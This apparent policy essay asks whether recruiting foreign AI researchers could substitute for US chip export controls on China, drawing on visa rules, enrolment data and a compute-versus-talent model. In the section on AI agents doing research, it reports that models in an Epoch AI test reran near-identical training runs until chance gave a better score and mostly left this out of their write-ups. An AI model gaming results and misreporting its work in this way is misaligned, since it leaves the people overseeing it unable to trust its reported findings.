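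People also gain from research done abroad. Esposito projects that without it, American innovation productivity would be 48 per cent lower in the eleven fields Congress has designated as critical, which include AI and semiconductors. Esposito simulated barriers to the flow of ideas, not to the movement of people, so the figure does not estimate the effect of restricting immigration.

The data are 360,419 papers funded by the National Science Foundation, each with the shortest chain of citations that links it to a patent. Most chains begin and end in the United States, but foreign researchers wrote 56 per cent of the papers in between. Esposito then deleted citations that cross the American border at random and let each chain reconnect by the shortest remaining route. The measure of productivity is

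productivity = chains that end in an American patent ÷ American intermediate papers on those chains

| Cross-border citations deleted | Chains ending in American patents | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Half | −11% | −9% |
| All | −16% | −50% |
| All, critical fields only | −20% | −48% |

The losses are large only when Americans can use no foreign science at all. When Esposito deleted a tenth of the citations, slightly more chains ended in American patents, because Americans patented some ideas that foreigners would otherwise have patented.

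Much of the 50 per cent loss also follows from how productivity is defined. Before the deletions, American researchers wrote 54.7 per cent of the intermediate papers on chains that end in American patents. If the border were completely closed, they would have to write all of them, so productivity would fall by about 45 per cent even if no chain got longer or disappeared. Esposito also assigns each paper to the country where its last author works, so a Chinese-born professor at Stanford counts as American. The simulation supports the claim that American inventors rely heavily on foreign science, but it does not estimate what tighter visa rules would cost.

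### Where do the leading researchers train and work?

The most cited count of AI researchers is the Global AI Talent Tracker, by the think tank MacroPolo. It covers researchers whose papers were accepted in 2019 and 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. MacroPolo treats these researchers as roughly the top 20 per cent of the field, and those whose papers were chosen for full talks as the top 2 per cent.

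| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20%: first degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Top 20%: first degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Top 20%: working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Top 20%: working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Top 2%: first degree from China | 10% | 26% |
| Top 2%: first degree from the United States | 35% | 28% |
| Top 2%: working in the United States | 65% | 57% |

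In 2022 the United States employed about twice as many elite researchers as it had educated as undergraduates. But its share of elite researchers was falling, mainly because China was educating many more researchers and more of them were finding work there. The count is four years old, and it probably understates the American share because it leaves out people at secretive companies who do not publish.

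Top Chinese AI researchers who have settled in the United States mostly stay. In 2025, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up on 100 who were working at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 data. Despite six years of trade war, visa trouble and suspicion, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had moved to one in China.

Newcomers are a different matter. According to Stanford's AI Index 2026, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent fall in the last year alone. Together the two figures imply that arrivals had already dropped by 45 per cent before that last year:

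1 − (0.11 / 0.20) = 0.45

A fall in arrivals takes years to reduce the total number of researchers, especially if so few of those already in the country leave. But most of the researchers in the Carnegie study first came as students or early in their careers, so fewer arrivals at those stages would eventually leave the United States with fewer researchers to retain.

### Is DeepSeek a case for talent?

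DeepSeek's staff are often cited as an example because the company succeeded with a modest number of chips. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, traced the careers of the people who wrote five DeepSeek papers. Of the roughly 200 whose history they could establish, more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution and then gone back. Kraus reports that DeepSeek's main contributors were comparable to OpenAI's researchers by some citation measures.

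Kraus argues that talent was DeepSeek's main advantage, since neither its compute nor its data was exceptional. DeepSeek's efficient engineering fits this view, but the company also had far more chips than almost any university. People cite DeepSeek because it succeeded, so to separate talent from luck or compute, we would also need to know how many equally gifted Chinese teams achieved little.

The career histories suggest that American immigration policy has limited reach. Easier visas might have kept some of the quarter of researchers who had been to the United States, but would have made less difference to those who never applied, unless better prospects abroad had persuaded them to leave China. Chinese universities can now train frontier researchers at home, which was much rarer when most of the best Chinese students went to America for their doctorates.

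### American visa policy in December 2026

The Trump administration has mostly made it harder for foreign researchers to come to the US, usually for reasons unrelated to AI. David Sacks said before taking office as AI adviser that "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy".

The best-known measure is a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which President Trump imposed by proclamation in September 2025. Employers had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000. Few employers ever paid the new fee, and it did not apply to people already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026).

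Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is legal. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged it, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. Sorokin held that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised. On 24 July an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend his ruling. In September Trump extended the fee until 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, points out that the president was renewing a fee the courts had blocked. A separate order that month told officials to look more closely at employers accused of laying off Americans while using the visa.

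The government is also trying another way to collect the money. In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a fee of $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the cap. The proposal relies on the department's power to recover the costs of the immigration system, which may be easier to defend in court than a proclamation. The fee would also apply much more widely, because it has no exception for foreign students who have graduated from American universities. If employers still used all 85,000 visas, they would pay about $8.8 billion a year.

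Leading AI developers could afford the fee. Spread over a three-year visa, it comes to about $34,000 a year, which is little for a company that pays its researchers millions. It would be a much greater burden for a start-up hiring a new graduate. Universities would not have to pay the proposed fee on petitions exempt from the cap.

Since the March 2026 round, the government has also weighted lottery entries by the wage offered. It sorts jobs into four wage levels within each occupation and region, and enters a candidate four times at the top level, three times at the third, and so on down to once at the lowest. The government expected this to change the chance of selection as follows.

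| Wage level | Equal lottery | Weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|
| IV (highest) | 30% | 61% |
| III | 30% | 46% |
| II | 30% | 31% |
| I (lowest) | 30% | 15% |

The weights favour people who earn a lot for their occupation, whatever it is. Kraus gives the example of a mid-career event planner who could outrank an early-career AI engineer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the draft rule would raise the median salary of H-1B workers by only 3 per cent. Top AI companies pay so well that their candidates should usually reach the highest level, so the new lottery probably helps them and hurts smaller companies that hire recent graduates.

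Students matter more in the long run because many later become the workers companies sponsor. In August 2025 the administration proposed to admit students for at most four years at a time, instead of for as long as their course lasts. Most doctorates take longer than that, so most doctoral students would need an extension to finish. In a survey of foreign students who planned to complete a doctorate and stay, 18 per cent said they would definitely not have chosen the United States under such a rule, and another 31 per cent said they probably would not have. People often do not act on such answers, but losing even half of these students would be a large loss.

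Enrolments have already fallen. In the 2025/26 academic year the number of new foreign students dropped by 18 per cent to 228,123, according to Childs (2026), in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*. The number of master's students fell by 22 per cent, but the number of doctoral students, who matter most for research, rose by 3 per cent. The following autumn brought another drop of 15 per cent in new students at the 809 institutions that replied to a survey, as reported in The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). Two such falls in a row leave the intake about 30 per cent lower:

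1 − (0.82 × 0.85) ≈ 0.30

The total number of foreign graduate students at these institutions also fell by 15 per cent. Among institutions with declines, 88 per cent cited the visa application process as a reason and 70 per cent cited travel restrictions, while only 45 per cent cited costs. Ted Mitchell, head of the American Council on Education, was especially worried about graduate students who had already started but decided not to return.

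Employers will notice the change only gradually. The number of foreign graduates working under Optional Practical Training grew by 14 per cent in 2025/26, because earlier classes were large, but fell by 6 per cent in the autumn of 2026. A master's course takes up to two years, so most of the effect of the smaller classes is still to come.

### China's visas, bonuses and travel limits

China recruits mainly among its own citizens abroad. The Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered scientists money, laboratories and housing to come back. A 2023 study in *Science* by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that the plan's branch for young researchers attracted strong scientists, although the very best were more likely to stay abroad. Those who returned published about 28 per cent more papers than similar colleagues who had not, mostly because they had more funding and larger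 teams. Paying scientists to return can therefore work if the country also funds their research.

China stopped promoting the plan openly after the US began investigating its participants. Reuters reported in 2023 that a less public programme called Qiming had taken over much of its role, recruiting in sensitive fields such as semiconductors. It offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. These sums are large for a professor but small for a senior researcher at OpenAI or Meta.

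China introduced the K visa in October 2025 for young foreigners with degrees in science and technology. Applicants need no job offer or invitation from a Chinese employer, whereas the H-1B requires a sponsor. The visa began just after Trump announced the $100,000 H-1B fee, and many commentators presented it as a rival to the H-1B. It is doubtful that the visa can attract many AI researchers. China is a difficult country to settle in for people who do not speak Chinese, permanent residence is rare, and many young Chinese graduates, who are struggling to find work, objected to the visa online.

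The Chinese government has also tried to keep people from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. DeepSeek reportedly kept some employees' passports. Manus, which makes AI agents, had moved its headquarters to Singapore, but in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of its founders from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

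These limits would weaken any American effort to recruit from Chinese companies, since a visa doesn't help someone who can't leave China. They may also hurt China's own recruitment, because a Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home has to consider that leaving again might be hard.

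## Could talent policy replace chip controls?

Talent policy could make up for some of what the United States would lose by dropping the chip controls, but that is no reason to drop them, because the government can keep the controls and recruit more researchers too. On the middle estimate of how much compute the controls withhold, the American lead in researchers would have to grow by an eighth at the low end, or double at the high end, to make up for dropping them. Replacing chips with people also gets harder as AI agents do more of the research, since the agents run on chips.

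People who want to compete for researchers instead of restricting chips often run three claims together:

1. The United States should do more to attract and keep researchers.
2. Doing so would help the American position in AI more than the chip controls do.
3. The United States should therefore drop the controls.

The studies of immigrant scientists give good grounds for recruiting more of them, but not for dropping the chip controls. Even if recruitment does more good than the controls, the government can do both. Recruitment would be a reason to drop the controls only if the two policies interfered with each other. If the controls do more harm than good, the government should drop them whether or not it changes its visa rules.

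Chip controls and talent policy barely compete for money or staff. Congress and the Department of Homeland Security write the visa rules, and BIS writes the chip rules. BIS spent about $191 million in 2025, and the proposed $100,000 H-1B fee would raise that much every eight days if employers still used all the visas. Loosening one set of rules does not improve the other. When BIS eased its rule on H200 chips in January 2026, the administration was also trying to charge employers that fee for each new foreign engineer.

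### How many researchers would replace the chips?

A simple model gives a sense of scale, though it is only an illustration. Suppose that

relative progress = (compute ratio)^a × (talent ratio)^b

The compute ratio is American compute divided by Chinese compute, and the talent ratio is the same for researchers, weighted by ability. The exponents a and b measure how strongly progress responds to each. If dropping the controls halved the compute ratio, the talent ratio would have to rise by a factor of

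2^(a/b)

to leave relative progress where it was. That means doubling it if a = b, or multiplying it by about 1.4 if talent matters twice as much as compute (b = 2a).

Halving is an extreme case, roughly matching the 2025 estimate in which every assumption favours the controls. On the middle estimate, the compute ratio would have been 4.4 without the controls instead of 5.6, so the talent ratio would have had to rise by a factor of (5.6/4.4)^(a/b) to compensate, which is a 27 per cent increase if a = b.

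Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) give the most direct measurement of a and b in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They studied 136 models for recognising images and objects, published between 2012 and 2021. To measure talent, they trained a neural network to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' records. One per cent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and one per cent more talent with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent. Talent therefore mattered nearly twice as much, but this was in a field where a small team could still do leading work on a few chips.

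Companies' current spending points the other way. If another dollar of chips brought more progress than another dollar of salaries, a sensible company would move money from salaries to chips until an extra dollar brought the same progress on either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, each input's share of spending then equals its exponent. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from serving users. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent between two and a half and three times as much on compute for research and training as on staff.

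*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt whose exponents, 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour, fall between these estimates.

| Evidence | a/b | Rise in talent ratio if the compute ratio halves | Rise if it falls from 5.6 to 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-vision papers, 2012–2021 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 13 to 15% |
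| Greenblatt's formula | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 22% |
| Anthropic's spending, 2025 | 1.4 | 2.7 times | 41% |
| Z.ai's spending, first half of 2025 | 2.5 | 5.8 times | 85% |
| MiniMax's spending, first nine months of 2025 | 3.0 | 7.8 times | 104% |

The spending figures are rough. The staff costs include salespeople and managers as well as researchers, so compute may matter even more than the table suggests. But a salary reflects only what a researcher is worth to one employer, while a good idea can spread to the rest of the industry. The idea can also spread to China, and then it doesn't add to the American lead.

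The formula may also have the wrong form, because it assumes that a country can always make up for missing chips with enough people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how much more compute per employee the companies used as chips became cheaper relative to salaries, and used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution between people and chips. The formula above sets this elasticity to 1. A higher number means that people and chips replace each other more easily, and 0 means that adding more of one doesn't help without more of the other.

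Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but a figure indistinguishable from 0 when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, so the question is still open. If the figure near 0 is right, each country's progress depends on whichever input it lacks. Chinese developers say they lack chips, so selling them chips would speed them up. Extra researchers would do little for an American laboratory that has no spare compute for their experiments.

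Experiments use most of the compute that goes into developing models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that, besides final training runs, companies use compute to generate training data, test ideas at various scales and train models they never release. A newly recruited researcher needs a share of that compute.

Raising the talent ratio this far by immigration alone would also be hard. Of roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers in MacroPolo's count for 2022, 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, a ratio of 1.5. To double it without recruiting from China, the United States would need 84 per cent of this group, but only 72 per cent worked outside China. Each researcher who moves from China to the United States raises the American share and lowers China's, but doubling the ratio this way would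 still take more than a third of the group's members in China. A 27 per cent rise would take about one in seven, and Beijing already stops some of its best people from travelling.

### What if AI agents do the research?

An AI agent that can do a researcher's work turns compute into research labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of AI development in which people do some research tasks and copies of the best AI do the rest. As AI improves, each chip does more research, and fewer tasks need a person.

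The simple model can take this into account. Suppose that agents supply a share m of research labour and that their number depends on compute. If the compute ratio halves, the talent ratio then has to rise by a factor of

2^((a + mb) / (b(1 − m)))

When agents do half the work, the factor rises from two to eight if a = b, and from 1.4 to four if b = 2a. Recruiting therefore becomes a poor substitute for chips well before agents can do all of the work.

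The strongest evidence that AI is greatly speeding up AI development comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

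Tadepalli objects that researchers who have ideas faster also need more chips to test them, so Anthropic would have bought more compute for research. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. This disagreement hardly affects the choice between chips and talent. Agents and experiments both run on compute, so much of the extra progress came from chips either way.

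AI agents' results are less impressive in tests of independent research. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to match a recent human training method, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. The figure had looked like 35 per cent before they corrected for how much the model's method slowed training. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mostly did not mention this. Someone therefore has to check every result, which uses up some of the time that agents save researchers.

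In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Most earlier tests used narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study. METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

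Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI research had begun to accelerate by itself, without more people or chips. They calculated that this would happen if each one-point rise in a model's score on Epoch AI's index made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated the actual effect at 9 per cent and rising.

Agents do a great deal of engineering but are unreliable at choosing what to study and judging the results, so people who are good at those things are more valuable for now. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, the research tasks depend on one another, so the ones that only people can do slow the rest. A country therefore gains more from admitting a few hundred people with excellent judgement than from admitting many more to write routine code. It also has to admit them soon, because a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in about 2032,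 and agents may do much of that student's intended work by then.

### What each policy can reach

| | Chip controls | Talent policy |
|---|---|---|
| American AI | No direct benefit; some lost sales | Speeds it up |
| Chinese commercial AI | Slow it by limiting compute | Slows it only if researchers leave China or do not go back |
| Chinese military AI | Make chips dearer and scarcer, but cannot stop small purchases | No direct effect |
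| Time to take effect | Days for new sales; years before old chips lose their value | Weeks for a named expert; five years or more for new doctorates |
| If the government changes its mind | It can allow sales at once, but cannot recall chips it has let go | Researchers who have settled mostly stay |
| Main costs | Lost sales, enforcement, retaliation, friction with allies | Competition for some jobs, some risk of theft; visas themselves cost little |

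Whether talent policy could replace the controls depends on what the controls are for. Recruiting researchers would not keep chips from China's weapons designers or surveillance authorities. It also would not stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, but it would give Americans less reason to worry if they did.

For the broader aim of staying ahead, a gain in talent lets the US government give up some of its lead in compute, but only if it is satisfied with an overall lead of a certain size. If it wants the largest possible lead, as Sullivan did, better recruitment never makes the controls redundant, because in the model dropping them reduces relative progress by the same percentage however many researchers the United States has.

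People who mainly fear an AI catastrophe have another reason not to treat chip controls and recruitment as equivalent. Both widen the American lead, but chip controls do so by slowing China, while recruitment does so by speeding up American developers. Reaching superintelligence sooner is a drawback if nobody yet knows how to control it. This objection doesn't apply to recruits who work on safety, so people with this concern might favor visas for safety researchers in particular.

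Talent policy can also draw researchers away from a rival. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, has proposed a visa for AI experts from selected NATO and Five Eyes countries, partly to "deprive China of top researchers". But few researchers from those countries would otherwise have gone to China. The visa would exclude people from China and India, who face the longest waits for American green cards. Opening it to Chinese researchers would weaken China more, but would also increase the risk of theft.

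### Where the two policies conflict

Deemed-export rules are the clearest legal conflict between chip controls and recruiting foreign talent. When a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. A company that hires a Chinese engineer to work on controlled chipmaking equipment may therefore need a licence before the engineer can start, and employers applying for an H-1B visa must certify whether the job requires such a licence. Employers who need to fill a job quickly may hire someone else to avoid the delay.

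The controls place a fairly narrow burden on employing foreign researchers in the US. BIS left deemed exports (sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals in the US) out of the licence requirement for AI chips, and the rules do not cover permanent residents or ordinary university research intended for publication. Faster green cards would therefore remove much of the conflict between the controls and hiring foreign researchers, without changing the chip controls.

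US export controls also restrict people directly. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month. The rule deprives those companies of experienced staff, but it also gives Chinese engineers who might one day go home a reason to refuse a green card.

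The United States has also applied the reasoning behind the chip controls to visas. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that this could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. A government that thinks it cannot separate civilian from military chip buyers in China will easily conclude the same about students. But unlike a chip, which works equally well for any owner, a researcher who settles in the United States is no longer available to the Chinese army.

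The China Initiative did the most visible damage. The Justice Department ended it in February 2022, after a little over three years. MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage, and that only about a quarter had been convicted by late 2021. Around the time it ended, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave. Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers in the Carnegie study stayed. The fear may matter more for researchers who are still deciding whether to come.

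Amy Nice, who led the White House's work on international science talent, overstated the case when she argued in Defense One's *US Should Lower Barriers to Foreign Tech Talent, Experts Say* that the benefits of having Chinese scholars in American laboratories always outweigh the risks. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while setting up a business in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs, and that a colleague scanned his badge so that he appeared to be in the office when he was in China. Better monitoring of files and buildings might have caught this early, and it would work against thieves of any nationality.

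The chip controls make thefts like this less useful. A thief can carry a chip design out of the country on a laptop, but the controls bar TSMC from manufacturing it for a company on the Entity List. A method for training on 100,000 chips has limited value to a developer with 5,000. The exception is a method that saves compute, because developers who are short of compute benefit most from it.

A newer conflict concerns AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to apply for licences before giving any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States, access to its two most advanced models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. One of them, Fable 5, was still unavailable on 26 June, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets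 a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). By November the public could use a newer version.

That order controlled models, not chips, but it shows how an export rule can undo a talent policy. If a developer had to keep its best models from foreign staff, many of its researchers could not do their jobs. Chip controls do not raise this problem, because a foreign researcher can use an H100 in California without anyone exporting it.

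### Narrower controls and open immigration

Most of these conflicts come from treating people as security risks because of their nationality. The government can soften those measures and still restrict chips broadly. It could investigate individuals only on specific evidence and give green cards quickly to the researchers it most wants. Exempting people with AI doctorates from the per-country limit on green cards would require an act of Congress but no changes to BIS's chip rules.

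In RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China*, Daniel Bob, a former Senate adviser on Asian trade, also proposes narrowing the controls. He would end blanket commercial bans but keep controls on advanced lithography, military users and "AI systems with direct battlefield relevance". He combines this with fast visas for scientists and engineers with doctorates, which could be adopted without narrowing the controls. The narrower controls would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system. BIS would have to identify the real buyer, and the smuggling cases suggest that this is what it does worst.

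A limit based on the product is easier to apply. The United States could keep allowing H200 sales to China under a cap and withholding Blackwell chips and chipmaking equipment, roughly as it does now, while making it much easier for researchers to come. China would get somewhat more compute than under a complete ban, and American companies would keep some sales. The amount of extra compute would depend partly on the Chinese government, which has been turning H200s away.

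Even if talent policy could replace the controls, the United States should recruit researchers before lifting them. Researchers take years to arrive and become productive, and the number of new foreign students is falling. Chinese developers would be using the chips within weeks of delivery, and Washington could not take them back if the researchers never came.
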